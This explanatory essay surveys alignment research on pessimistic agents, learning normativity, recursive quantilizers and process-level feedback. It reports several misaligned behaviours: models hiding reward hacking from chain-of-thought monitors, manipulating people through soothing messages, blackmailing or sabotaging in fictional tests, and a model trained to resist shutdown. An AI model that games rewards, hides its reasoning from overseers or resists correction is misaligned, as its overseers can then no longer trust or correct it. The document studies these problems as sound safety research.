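A pessimistic system may also avoid trying anything new, and so never find out that its pessimistic assumptions were wrong. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this by giving a pessimistic agent a mentor, such as a person, who can act in its place. The agent gathers a set of world models, starting with the most probable and adding more until their total probability passes a chosen level. It then plans for the worst model in the set.

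Suppose the level is 95% and four models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. The agent keeps the first three. It scores an action worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 under them at its lowest value, 0.1, so it prefers an action worth 0.4 under all three. If evidence later changes the probabilities to 80%, 17%, 2% and 1%, the agent keeps only the first two models. The first action now scores 0.8, so the agent takes it.

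Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even if its designers never described that event. Suppose nobody has ever released a certain chemical. One model describes the world correctly, and another agrees with it except that all reward stops once someone releases the chemical. Both models fit everything the agent has seen equally well, so its observations don't change their relative probability. If the second model started out a thousandth as probable as the first, an agent that covers more than 99.9% of the probability keeps planning for the second model and does not release the chemical.

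The agent lets the mentor take a step when the mentor seems likely to do better than the agent's own worst-case plan. The mentor's actions then give the agent evidence it would have been too cautious to collect itself. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero.

The protection covers only what has never happened before, so it no longer applies after the mentor has released the chemical a single time. The proof also requires the agent's models to include a correct description of the world, and the calculations are far beyond any real computer. Like the robot in the off-switch game, the agent eventually stops asking. It still plans for the worst, but this protects people only from dangers that at least one of its remaining models includes.

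## Learning how to learn values

A quantilizer limits the harm that a faulty value function can do, but its designers still have to supply the value function, the trusted distribution and the fraction q. The designers of a pessimistic agent have to supply a set of models that includes the true one. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski asks whether a system could learn such inputs, along with the rules for learning them.

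### An argument with no natural stopping point

Demski starts from the familiar point that no written value function is safe under strong optimisation, so the machine has to learn one by a rule that people specify. If that rule is wrong, the machine can end up taking over its own reward signal or manipulating people. Even a machine that can do neither can't infer values from behaviour alone, because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour fits any values unless someone adds normative assumptions.

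Armstrong proposes putting these assumptions into the machine's prior, the probabilities it starts with. With the right prior, a Bayesian learner needs no perfectly reliable data, because it can treat everything it observes as evidence about values it never observes. But then people have to specify the prior. The machine could learn it by imitating how people weigh evidence, which Demski thinks would solve most of the problem. People don't endorse all of their own reactions, though, so they would want the machine to drop some of what it copied, which requires another rule for choosing what to drop.

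Demski argues that each step up helps somewhat, because people can offer a roughly correct criterion and useful feedback at every level. But each step also leaves a new specification problem. If the designer stops at some level, the system can treat that level's criterion as final, so Demski prefers a system that learns at every level at once. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* adds that designers usually intend a written criterion as a rough guide to good outcomes, while the machine treats it as an exact definition. Learning at every level would let people correct this mistake at any level where they had made it.

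The claim that every step helps is plausible but unproven. Suppose a fixed rule misreads 10% of instructions, a learned rule misreads 1%, and learning how to learn reduces this to 0.1%. A designer could then stop after two or three steps and lose very little. If people's advice gets worse at higher levels, another step could add errors. The proposal is most useful when errors at the upper levels still do damage and people still know how to reduce them.

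### Learning a language without a final authority

Demski's main example is language. Children hear and read plenty of mistakes, yet they learn to tell mistakes from correct usage instead of copying both. Speakers can usually recognise an error, even one of their own, but they are sometimes wrong. Grammar books give rules that hold in most cases, but linguists have never found a set that covers every case. Children are usually fluent before anyone teaches them the rules.

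Nearly everyone learns to use language correctly, even though usage, people's judgments of what is correct, and stated rules are all inconclusive evidence. People can also recognise writing better than their own. A model that only imitates human text should reproduce human errors, but readers would notice if a model never misspelt a word and always argued clearly. Demski wants machines to learn right conduct in the same way and calls this aim "learning normativity". In Demski's view, norms come out of complex negotiations between people and need not maximise any set of values.

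In a 2021 review written with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy objects that language has no single correct usage to learn. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and readers of different genres expect different things. A superhuman writer would therefore be better than people at many separate tasks, each with its own norms, but no closer to a single ideal. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* (Saarinen, 2024) makes a similar point about values, with the example that most people think it is fine to leave a party early, but not their sister's bachelorette party.

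Demski could accept much of this, since a system can also learn which norms apply. When a reader suggested that the rules of language fail mainly because usage keeps changing, Demski replied that the difficulty would remain even if English stopped changing today. The objection is more serious where people's norms conflict and people also disagree about how to resolve the conflict, as Spizzirri argues they do. Two systems could then learn from the same feedback and reach different conclusions, and no fact would make either conclusion wrong.

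### The requirements applied to one instruction

Demski turns the argument into a list of requirements. A home assistant that controls the heating can illustrate them. Someone tells it, "Let me know if the hall gets cold." Taken literally, this is a request for a message, but the assistant may later work out that the person wanted a warm hall.

A loss function scores how badly a system is doing, and training adjusts the system to lower that score. Demski's requirement of "no perfect loss function" means designers should never expect to have one that is safe to optimise without limit. Suppose an assistant controls the heating in a hall and reports when the hall is cold. If it scores itself on how promptly it reports the cold, it can do very well by letting the hall get cold often. It may instead run the heating all night if it scores itself on the hall's warmth.

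"No perfect feedback" means that any piece of evidence may be wrong. The person may have said "hall" and meant the nursery, or the microphone may have distorted the word. The assistant has to be able to conclude later that the evidence was wrong, however clear the words seemed.

Uncertain feedback lets people show how sure they are. They can state the probability the assistant should end up with (a Jeffrey update) or only how strongly the feedback counts (virtual evidence). Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 10% chance that a person wants warmth, and the person's tone is four times as likely if they want it as if they don't. Treating the tone as virtual evidence raises the probability to 31%, and a second, independent hint of the same strength raises it to 64%. A Jeffrey update to 80% would ignore what the assistant knew before about whether the person wants warmth, so whoever chose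 that number would have to get it right.

Neither method gives reinterpretable feedback, whose meaning the system can revise as it learns more about the people who gave it. Demski wants a system to be able to discover that a whole type of feedback, such as judgements people make just before lunch, is unreliable. It should keep what it learned from the labels "fruit" and "vegetable" even if it later decides that the distinction is poor. It should also consider several meanings at once, since people who call something "weird" may mean that it is unusual or bad.

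The assistant would therefore have to store the person's words as well as its first interpretation of them. Suppose it starts with a 30% probability that "let me know" meant the person wanted warmth, not just information. After each of the assistant's first three messages, somebody goes straight to the dial, which is 90% likely if they wanted warmth and 50% likely if they only wanted to know. The probability that they wanted warmth rises to 71%, and the assistant can use it to reinterpret every earlier "let me know".

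Learning at all levels extends this to the rules behind each step. *Four Motivations* counts information about the task itself as the first level, information about the value function as the second, and information about how to learn the value function as the third. For the assistant, the levels might look like this:

| Level | What the assistant learns | What a person might say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether to heat the hall now | "It's too cold in here." |
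| 2 | How the household weighs warmth against cost | "I'd rather wear a jumper than pay more." |
| 3 | How to infer values from what people say | "If I mention a problem, I usually want you to fix it." |
| 4 | How to judge such rules of inference | "Be suspicious of a rule that makes your job easier." |

People run out of things to say after a few levels, so Demski also requires sharing between levels, so that lessons from one level carry over to others. Occam's razor is useful at nearly all levels, though it isn't enough on its own. Another lesson is that people leave things unsaid. This applies to both the instruction about the hall and the advice at level 3, because someone who wants problems fixed doesn't want the assistant to order a new roof after a remark about a leak. *Four Motivations* argues that without sharing, the higher levels stay so uncertain that the system can hardly learn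 at the lower ones. The list also includes process-level feedback, which judges how a system reached an answer.

### Recursive quantilizers

To show that a system might meet these requirements together, Demski sketched a design with quantilizers as its parts. An ordinary quantilizer takes a value function V, a safe distribution S and an optimisation parameter p, which is the fraction called q in the previous section. It then produces an output o. In a recursive quantilizer, a single object, or tuple, contains all four:

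(V, S, p, o)

Here o is the plan or text that people want, V scores other tuples, and S is a distribution over tuples. Each tuple would have to be a program or neural network that computes these parts as needed, since they are too large to store in a table.

The system uses three existing tuples to select a new one. It takes V from the first, S from the second and p from the third, then picks at random from the top fraction p of S, as ranked by V. It could give the new tuple's output to the user at this point. But the three tuples it used also need to be selected, which requires nine more, and selecting those nine requires another 27. A tree with ten levels has 59,049 tuples at the bottom.

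Demski looks for a stationary distribution over tuples instead of choosing a number of levels. If the system draws three tuples from a stationary distribution and uses them to select a new one, the new tuple follows the same distribution, so adding more levels does not change the distribution.

Many distributions have this property, including useless and dangerous ones, and the starting tuples determine which one the process reaches. Suppose every tuple is either good or bad, and a new tuple is good whenever at least two of the three that selected it are good. If 60% of the starting tuples are good, the share rises to 65% after one round, 72% after two and 99.8% after six. If 40% are good, the share falls to 0.2% after six rounds. Demski has the system keep a probability for each possible starting distribution rather than for each starting tuple, because a mixed start doesn't lead to the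 same mixture at the end.

Feedback changes these probabilities. Suppose two starting distributions are equally likely. The first eventually produces tuples that let the hall go cold 50% of the time, and the second produces tuples that do so 10% of the time. When a person marks a cold hall as bad, a simple update multiplies the two probabilities by the shares of acceptable outputs, 0.5 and 0.9, and rescales them. The second distribution's probability rises to 64%.

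Feedback at other levels works the same way. A remark about cost counts against tuples whose V ignores cost, and records of human behaviour count against tuples whose S fits them badly. Advice on what makes a distribution safe counts against tuples whose V evaluates other tuples' distributions badly. This requires an enormous amount of computation, because the system has to build a large tree and run it many times to find out what a starting distribution leads to.

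### What the first design got wrong

By Demski's own assessment, the design did well on learning at all levels and on managing without a perfect loss function, but it failed in two ways. It never revises the update it makes from a piece of feedback, and it doesn't use what it learns about interpretation to interpret later feedback from people. Suppose the assistant has counted "let me know" against every tuple that doesn't send messages. If it later learns that the phrase usually requests a remedy, the old update stands, and the next "let me know" produces another just like it.

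A harmful starting tuple could also favour successors that look innocent but contain a subtle fault. By the time the process settles, the tuple is gone but the fault persists. Objecting to tuples of that kind then changes nothing, because they no longer occur. People could instead object to the tuple in the starting distribution, but no earlier tuple selected it, so the system has no pattern of bad selection to learn from.

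Demski proposes to fix this by assigning probabilities directly to stationary distributions, so that a harmful tuple at the start would also be present at the end, where people can object to it. But nobody knows how to find these distributions without running the process, including its harmful tuples.

### Listening and reinterpreting at once

Demski tried to repair both failures a few weeks later in *Recursive Quantilizers II*. The post adds two conflicting requirements. People must always be able to correct the system, so their feedback must never stop having an effect. But the system must also be able to interpret feedback as meaning something quite different from what people said, which means it can dismiss any objection by reinterpreting it.

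The new design replaces tuples with question-answering systems, which can provide a value function, a safe distribution or the answer to an ordinary question. People supply the first value function and the first safe distribution, and all their feedback goes into one dataset. The first round of selection interprets this dataset naively, so it favours candidates that send a message when the hall is cold. The next round uses value functions from those candidates to interpret the same dataset less naively. The rounds continue until another round changes nothing, and by then the system may have concluded that the person wanted warmth.

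If people dislike the result, they add their objection to the dataset and start again. The first round applies the objection literally and rules out candidates that behave in the way it describes. It can also rule out candidates that don't mark others down for such behaviour. Only candidates that pass this test can reinterpret the objection in later rounds.

Restarting after every comment would be far too slow, so Demski suggests learning a less compute-intensive approximation after each round and adding feedback along the way. But then a half-trained system interprets the new feedback, and it may disregard a comment because it assigns a very high probability to people being mistaken. Demski acknowledges that this seriously threatens people's ability to correct the system.

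Repetition also weakens the guarantee that made quantilizers attractive. Suppose a random choice from the safe distribution leads to catastrophe one time in a million, and each round takes the top 10%. The risk is at most one in 100,000 after one round, but could be as high as 100% after six. It might be much lower if every round made the system better at spotting catastrophes. For example, if the first round added a risk of 0.1% and each later round added half as much as the one before, the total would stay below 0.2%. Demski hoped for an argument of this kind but didn't have one.

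A single poor selection can also spread. *Recursive Quantilizers II* argues that nothing in the process corrects for one, because a poor value function or a poor safe distribution is enough to spoil the result. This contradicts the earlier example's assumption that two good tuples could outvote a bad one. If a new candidate is good only when the sources of the value function and the safe distribution are both good, a population that starts out 99% good is 72% good after five rounds and almost entirely bad after ten.

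The safe distribution may also be impossible to supply. Suppose one candidate in a million fits people's feedback well and shares their values, and at least as many are equally coherent but have harmful values. To find a good one, the system must select from about the top millionth, where the quantilizer's upper limit on risk is 100% or more. A suggestion in the comments is to sample only small modifications of the current system and stop when none is clearly better. But even a small modification can be dangerous if the new system gives the same answers but prefers successors with different values. By this second post, Demski had begun to suspect that quantilizers were the wrong starting point.

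### Related proposals

The second design resembles iterated amplification, Christiano's proposal for building a capable system in rounds. In each round, a person answers questions with the help of copies of a model, and the model learns to imitate the person plus helpers. A human decides how to use the help at every stage. *Recursive Quantilizers II* says this may make the result safer but may also limit the system to strategies people can devise. Demski wants people to be able to change the method itself, so that the system can act on any improvement to its reasoning they can describe.

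In recursive reward modelling, people train assistants on easier tasks and use them to help judge harder ones. Like Demski's scheme, this breaks the problem of specifying a loss function into smaller problems. But *Learning Normativity* notes that recursive reward modelling doesn't take the same learning-to-learn approach or aim for one system that absorbs information at every level. For instance, the assistants could tell the household whether the hall had really stayed warm, but the rule that turns the household's verdict into a reward would not change.

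Learning the prior, also Christiano's idea, starts from the worry that a system whose every step people can follow will miss patterns that large networks find in masses of data. It tries to learn what people would conclude from all that data. This covers one important level, the system's starting assumptions. Demski objected that people's assumptions need correcting. A reader replied that the method can do better than plain imitation because it consults people who already have AI help. Demski still wanted a theory under which the system would routinely accept any further correction.

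### Treating feedback as a message

*Communication Prior as Alignment Strategy* (2020), by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, takes a different approach to the same problem. It proposes that a system start by assuming that people choose their words to communicate something, so the choice of words is itself evidence of what they mean.

In Wentworth's example, Alice has a red triangle, a blue square or a red circle, each equally likely, and wants Bob to know which. She can send only one of three messages:

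| Message | Bob's literal reading | Bob's reading if Alice chose the best message |
|---|---|---|
| "My object is round" | Circle | Circle |
| "My object is red" | Triangle or circle, 50% each | Triangle |
| "This is not a pipe" | Any of the three, 33% each | Square |

If Alice had the circle, she would have said that it was round, so "red" must mean the triangle. If she had the circle or the triangle, she would have had a better message than the one about the pipe, so that message must mean the square. Repeating the reasoning with these readings does not change them.

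A home assistant could likewise reason that people who ask about a cold hall usually want more than an answer. Wentworth suggests that a system could even treat its source code as a message from its programmers, and so recognise a bug as something they didn't mean. If its code and its model of people were close enough to correct at the start, the system would fix the remaining errors itself.

Nobody knows how closely the assumed model of communication must match real people. They don't think through many rounds of implications, and Alice and Bob could use many other codes as long as both knew which one. A wrong assumption can also do lasting damage. If Alice says "red" half the time when she has the circle, a third of all "red" messages come from circles. But Bob gives this possibility a probability of zero, and no later evidence can raise it. A reader pointed Wentworth to research in which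 literal interpretation proved more robust, presumably because it doesn't rule such cases out. Wentworth says the idea solves almost none of the core problems of alignment by itself, since it still needs a good enough model of people and a way to direct the system at their values.

Demski agreed that a system has to treat what people say as an attempt to communicate, and that recursive quantilizers didn't do this. But Demski thought it a mistake to start with a model of communication, because designers would have to hard-code it and the system might never get beyond it. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was "essentially no theory" to show that a system would. Demski's second design has a similar weakness, since its later rounds have to get beyond a naive first reading, and Demski couldn't show that they would.

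### How many levels are enough?

*Learning Normativity* suggests several ways out of the regress, and Jérémy doubts each of them. Learning a mapping from what people say to what they mean only restates the problem, because no feedback about the mapping is fully reliable either. Merging all the levels into one learner works only if the levels together contain a finite amount of useful information, so that feedback does not become more and more important at higher levels. A system that judges its own reasoning depends heavily on its starting point, and nothing guarantees that different starting points lead to the same norms. Jérémy still finds the agenda useful as a description of open problems.

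Rohin Shah, who reviewed both of Demski's posts for the *Alignment Newsletter*, questioned whether it is necessary to learn at every level. Shah's practical worry was that people judge poorly at high levels because they miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. For example, someone might agree that an assistant should fix every problem they mention, and see what is wrong with that rule only after they complain about their roof and the assistant hires roofers.

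In the discussion under *Recursive Quantilizers II*, Demski wrote that the system has to be able to accept feedback at any level, but people don't have to provide it at every level. Demski thought the system should work out what people would say if they could keep more levels in mind, not copy the poor judgements they make. Shah asked why the system needed to accept feedback at any level if nobody ever gave it above, say, level 5. Demski answered that some feedback applies at all levels at once, such as advice on how to reason about probabilities, and that no cut-off seemed right.

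Shah also thought the requirements were stronger than necessary, because a system with a reasonable idea of what it means to be helpful would probably be safe enough even if it interpreted feedback imperfectly. Shah suspected that the Boltzmann model works well mainly because it treats feedback as uncertain. Demski thought the model would fail in a much more capable system, because it implies that the action people choose most often is the one they value most, which is false wherever people err more often than not.

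A simple training rule can also produce a learner more sophisticated than the rule. Shah pointed out that training a language model on comparisons, using the Boltzmann model, could produce one that interprets instructions by what they imply. Chatbots now routinely pick up implied requests, which supports Shah's point. But a model can understand what people mean without acting on it. In tests by Højmark and colleagues, a late version of o3 kept or broke its promise largely according to what it believed the grader rewarded. Shah treats whether a network has learned the intended concept as a separate problem that more levels of feedback would not solve. Demski hopes that one system could handle both problems.

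The two also disagreed about how early feedback affects later learning. Shah argued that if the order of feedback matters, a few bad comments at the start could lock the system into misinterpreting all the rest, but if order doesn't matter, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski answered that the restart gives every comment the same role in the first round and still lets the system interpret it with more understanding in later rounds. Shah remained unconvinced, and the discussion ended there.

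Their deeper disagreement is about whether developers would notice in time that a method had stopped working. Shah accepts that any fixed interpretation would probably break in a sufficiently powerful system, but isn't looking for one method that works at every level of capability. In Shah's view, developers could use a fixed interpretation, test it thoroughly, restrict the system to a list of approved situations, and improve the method before building something more capable.

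Demski replied that this plan requires knowing how capable a system is, which its performance may not reveal. GPT-3, for example, could imitate far more kinds of writers than any person can, but when it imitated an ordinary writer, its answers looked no cleverer than that writer's. Safeguards that work for a system somewhat more capable than people could then fail without warning on one that is much more capable than it appears. Shah expected good safeguards to keep working after large increases in computing power and data. Neither offered evidence that would settle the question.

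### Letting people correct any belief

Demski developed these ideas further in *Pointing at Normativity*, a sequence of ten posts. By 2024 the emphasis had moved from quantilizers to the kinds of feedback a system can accept. Demski calls feedback partial if people can comment on only some of what the system represents, such as rewards and observations. The system explains those comments with hypotheses that nobody can comment on directly. In ordinary reinforcement learning, for example, no series of rewards can rule out the hypothesis that whatever earns reward is good. Feedback is complete if people can correct anything in the system, including the weight it gives to a hypothesis.

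The idea draws on logical induction, a theory that represents a system's beliefs as prices in a market where programs, called traders, bet on whether statements are true. Complete feedback lets people add any trader to this market, including one that bets against another trader. If the assistant kept treating "let me know" as only a request for a message, the household could add a trader that bet against that reading.

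The system would accept all the feedback it had already received, but it wouldn't automatically trust feedback it expected to receive in future. People would have to teach it which feedback is legitimate, and that feedback it could get by manipulating them doesn't count. For example, if the assistant predicts that a soothing message would stop the household complaining about the cold, it should not treat the predicted silence as approval.

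Demski argues that complete feedback is necessary for safety, because any system without it will contain some harmful hypotheses that people can't rule out. Complete feedback is not sufficient, since people still have to find the harmful hypotheses and object to them. A reader objected that a correction conflicts with the system's training if it makes the system's predictions worse, and that training may lead the system to circumvent the correction.

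Demski leaves another problem open. Designers want the system to count feedback obtained by manipulation as corrupt, so that it has no incentive to manipulate people. But a system that considers some future feedback corrupt has a reason to modify itself to ignore that feedback. If it does this and is wrong about which feedback is corrupt, people can no longer tell it about the mistake.

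## Feedback on how a system reasons

Someone who checks only a system's answers can miss a fault in how it reached them. Suppose the home assistant predicts a complaint about the cold hall and compares turning up the heating with telling the household that cool air is good for them. It turns up the heating because that is quicker. The household gets a warm hall and has nothing to object to, but the assistant treated changing their opinion as just as good as changing the temperature, so it may send the message another time if that is quicker.

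In process-level feedback, people judge how a system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. In this example, somebody would tell the assistant not to count silence as success, even though the hall is warm. In *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski describes this as telling a system that a pattern of thinking is good or bad without having to spell out its consequences.

### What counts as the process

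Demski wants process-level feedback to let people judge a system's computation itself, whether or not the system writes it down. Step-by-step grading, in which a person or a model marks each line of a written solution, is only a more detailed judgement of the system's output. Suppose the assistant estimates a heating bill by multiplying hours by power and then by price. A grader can confirm that every line is correct, but can't tell from the lines whether the system found the cost that way or started from an answer and wrote plausible steps to fit it.

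*Recursive Quantilizers II* describes what the data might look like. People would examine the source code or neural network of a candidate system and label it "ok" or "bad", starting with toy examples of bad behaviour. They would also watch candidates run and mark individual steps as bad. The system would learn to judge other candidates in the same way.

Whole-process feedback extends this to every adaptable part of a system, including the part that handles feedback. Suppose one component of the assistant chooses the heating, and a second adjusts the first based on people's comments about its reasoning. If the second responds to every criticism by making the reasoning harder to follow, people need a way to correct that component too. Otherwise a fault there could undo all their other corrections.

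Demski also hopes that this kind of feedback would help with inner alignment, which means that the trained system actually pursues the right thing. Rewarding the right thing in training, called outer alignment, does not guarantee this. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, recall an agent that earned rewards for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. No result during training could reveal the difference, but someone who could read the agent's plan might have seen it. *Learning Normativity* argues that if people could give the right feedback on everything inside a system, inner alignment would no longer be a separate problem.

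### Why good results may not rule out manipulation

Suppose the assistant gives equal probability to the hypothesis that its task is to keep the household comfortable and the hypothesis that its task is to get the household's approval. For 100 days, heating the hall is the easiest way to achieve both. The hypotheses predict the same actions and approval, so Bayesian updating leaves each at 50%.

They lead to different behaviour only when sending a soothing message becomes easier than heating the hall. If the message works, the household approves, and feedback on results counts in favour of sending it. Demski's literal model has this problem because it treats approval won by a sales pitch as genuine. Tampering with a reward signal raises the same problem. A model that traces reward to the device that delivers it can predict the reward better than one that traces it to what people value. With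 process-level feedback, people could reject the first model despite its better predictions.

*Learning Normativity* states that feedback on results can't eliminate manipulation, but offers no proof. People discover some manipulation afterwards and can then mark the result as bad. The system can learn from this, but it would fit the feedback equally well whether it had learned to avoid all manipulation or only manipulation that people discover.

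### Deleting one hypothesis favours its relatives

In a Bayesian system, process-level feedback means feedback on the hypotheses themselves. Someone who finds a bad hypothesis can set its probability to zero, but the system learns nothing from this about similar hypotheses.

Suppose a system assigns a probability of 0.2 to each of three hypotheses that treat silence as success in slightly different ways, and 0.4 to an unrelated fourth. Somebody finds one of the three and deletes it. The remaining probabilities add up to 0.8, so the system divides each by 0.8 to make them add up to one. The other two hypotheses that treat silence as success each rise from 0.2 to 0.25, even though the person meant to reject that way of thinking.

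*Learning Normativity* finds the same behaviour in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every possible program as a hypothesis. Programs that begin with the same code form a natural family. Deleting one lowers the family's total probability but raises the probability of each remaining member, so the deletion does not count against the others. A person would have to find and delete the harmful programs one at a time.

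*Four Motivations* connects this to a gap in learning theory. Existing theorems bound such a learner's error in predicting what it will observe, but give no similar guarantee for what it learns when people tell it which hypotheses are acceptable.

A second level of learning can supply the missing generalisation. Suppose the system also keeps track of whether whole families are bad. It starts with a 50% probability that a given family is bad, and assumes that members are bad 90% of the time in bad families and 10% of the time in good ones. Before any feedback, a member has a 50% chance of being bad. When a person marks one member as bad, the probability that the family is bad rises to 90%, and the chance that the next member is bad becomes

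0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%

A second bad member would raise it to 89%. The system can now weight each hypothesis by its chance of being sound. If the fourth hypothesis belongs to another family, about which nobody has said anything, its chance is still 50%, while each surviving relative's is 18%. After rescaling, the probabilities are:

| Hypothesis | Before feedback | After deletion alone | With a second level |
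|---|---|---|---|
| The one marked as bad | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Each of its two relatives | 20% | 25% | 13% |
| The unrelated hypothesis | 40% | 50% | 74% |

### Nothing judges the second level

The repair depends on the second level's figures of 90% and 10%. If that level instead assumed that members of every family are bad half the time, finding one bad member would leave the next one's chance of being bad at 50%, and people would again have to delete hypotheses one at a time. Somebody who looked inside the system might see this mistake but couldn't correct it, because they could comment only on the first level.

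The second level could also contain harmful hypotheses. For example, one second-level hypothesis might classify a hypothesis as bad if it treats silence as success, and another might do so only if people can see it treating silence as success. Both fit every label people have given, because people label only what they can see. *Four Motivations* points out that, without a reason to think otherwise, we should expect second-level hypotheses to be harmful as often as the ones they evaluate. Adding a third level to evaluate the second would leave the same problem, because nothing would evaluate the third.

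Demski therefore wants hypotheses that evaluate one another and themselves, with no top level exempt from evaluation. In the discussion under *Four Motivations*, a reader suggested that the system keep a log of its thoughts and have a component that reads the log and modifies the system, sometimes including the component itself. The reader noted that the component might remove its own ability to make further good changes, but thought a few people working part-time could probably solve such problems within a few years. Demski agreed that the obstacle might not take years to overcome, but said it isn't clear how such a system should update its beliefs.

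Suppose hypotheses A and B each endorse only themselves, and the system weights each endorsement by the probability of the hypothesis that gives it. A probability of 90% for A and 10% for B is then consistent, but so is the reverse. New evidence creates another problem. If a third hypothesis, C, gets part of its probability from A's endorsement, an observation that counts against A also lowers C. C then falls relative to B even if both predict the observation equally well, whereas ordinary Bayesian updating would leave the ratio between them unchanged. Demski suspected that such a system would have to violate Bayes' rule.

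Demski said that the difficulty would remain even with perfect tools for seeing inside a system. Each requirement might have an easy solution on its own, but the solutions might not work together.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Two results from 2026 bear on these ideas, although neither Google nor Anthropic designed its work to test Demski's proposal. Both concern language models, whose reasoning developers can partly see because many models write a chain of thought, text that works through a problem before the answer. *CoT Monitoring* (2025), an early OpenAI paper, presented monitoring this text as a promising way to catch reward hacking, in which a model scores well by taking shortcuts its developers didn't intend.

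In one training run, Google accidentally penalised a model whenever its chain of thought mentioned a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why the company avoids such penalties. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that wording related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

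If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, unmentioned ones would have risen from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted only mentioned shortcuts would have seen a modest improvement.

Simple incentives can produce this result. Suppose a coding task gives a reward of 1 for passing the tests and a penalty of 0.8 for mentioning a shortcut. Honest work passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The expected reward is then 0.4 for honest work, 0.2 for a shortcut that the model mentions, and 1 for a shortcut that it doesn't mention. The penalty makes honest work earn more than a mentioned shortcut, but the model earns the most by taking the shortcut without mentioning it.

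Google also compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could not see the reasoning. Wording about shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The penalty acted on the model's written account of its reasoning, which is only a proxy for the reasoning. This is much closer to step-by-step grading than to what Demski has in mind, but it shows what can happen when developers attempt process-level feedback without access to the process.

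*Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* (2026) suggests that not every reward on written reasoning does this kind of damage. It separates rewards that conflict with the rest of training from those that support it or are unrelated to it, and predicts trouble from the first kind. In one test, a model had to track a series of coin flips, and a conflicting penalty on length led it to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with confidence. Google's run seems to fit this description, since the model earned reward for taking shortcuts but lost reward for mentioning them.

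### Training on reasons

The Anthropic experiments approached reasoning from the other direction, by giving models good reasons to imitate. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. They then trained it further on different kinds of example:

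| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it behaves well and explains why | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More dilemmas with explanations | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

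Every example in the second row showed the model refusing to misbehave in a situation much like the test, but training on these examples removed less than a third of the misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues got the explanations in the third row by giving the model extra instructions, such as to be transparent and respect rules, while it wrote the examples. They removed these instructions before training.

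The advice examples were the least like the test, because a user faced the dilemma and the model only had to talk about it. They matched the best result with one twenty-eighth as much text. The model trained on them also misbehaved least overall in a separate, broader assessment. By contrast, Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, which brought its blackmail rate close to zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

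The content of the advice mattered more than its format. Before training, Claude rewrote each answer to follow Anthropic's constitution more closely. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, barely lower than with no further training.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. The stories could describe how a character reached a decision as well as what it did. In one experiment, training on both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In tests on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

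Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the principles behind good behaviour can work better than only showing it the behaviour, and that doing both seems to work best. This isn't process-level feedback in Demski's sense, because nobody judged how the model actually reached its answers. The researchers turned off the model's internal reasoning in the dilemma and advice examples, so the reasons appeared in the text a user would see. They don't fully understand why the methods work, and they say the methods would not prevent a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards.

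A smaller experiment raises doubts about how much of the benefit comes from the reasons. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small model to put its answers to mathematics questions in a box, then asked it questions on other subjects. It boxed 10.3% of those answers. When each training example began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, it boxed 94.5%. But an irrelevant sentence, "This is one question from a larger set of problems", also raised the figure to 62.5%, which de la Fuente and Conmy can't explain. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%. Stating the rule still worked best, but comparing it only with training on the examples alone would have exaggerated how much the sentence's content mattered.

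They also trained a model to argue against being shut down. The version with the most explicit reasons for its survival resisted shutdown most strongly in new situations. Explanations can therefore spread both good and bad behaviour to new situations, and people still have to decide which reasons a model should learn.

The effects may not last, either. In a separate alignment experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy found that later training on harmless, unrelated examples could erase the intended behaviour without reducing the model's abilities. The behaviour lasted better when the original training also included the model's own answers to ordinary questions.

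### How much people can read

Process-level feedback requires people to see how a system reasons, but the chain of thought shows only part of that reasoning, and a model may be able to control what it shows. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on a benchmark of how well models can control their written reasoning. The benchmark didn't exist when Google released the model, so nobody knew about this ability at the time.

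Developers can try to keep the chain of thought informative by hiding it from the grader, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that judging only the outputs can still make written reasoning less informative. A model that learns to produce safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking reasoning as well. Because each word depends on the words before it, safe-looking reasoning can also make a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both. The paper proposes two methods that reduce the problem.

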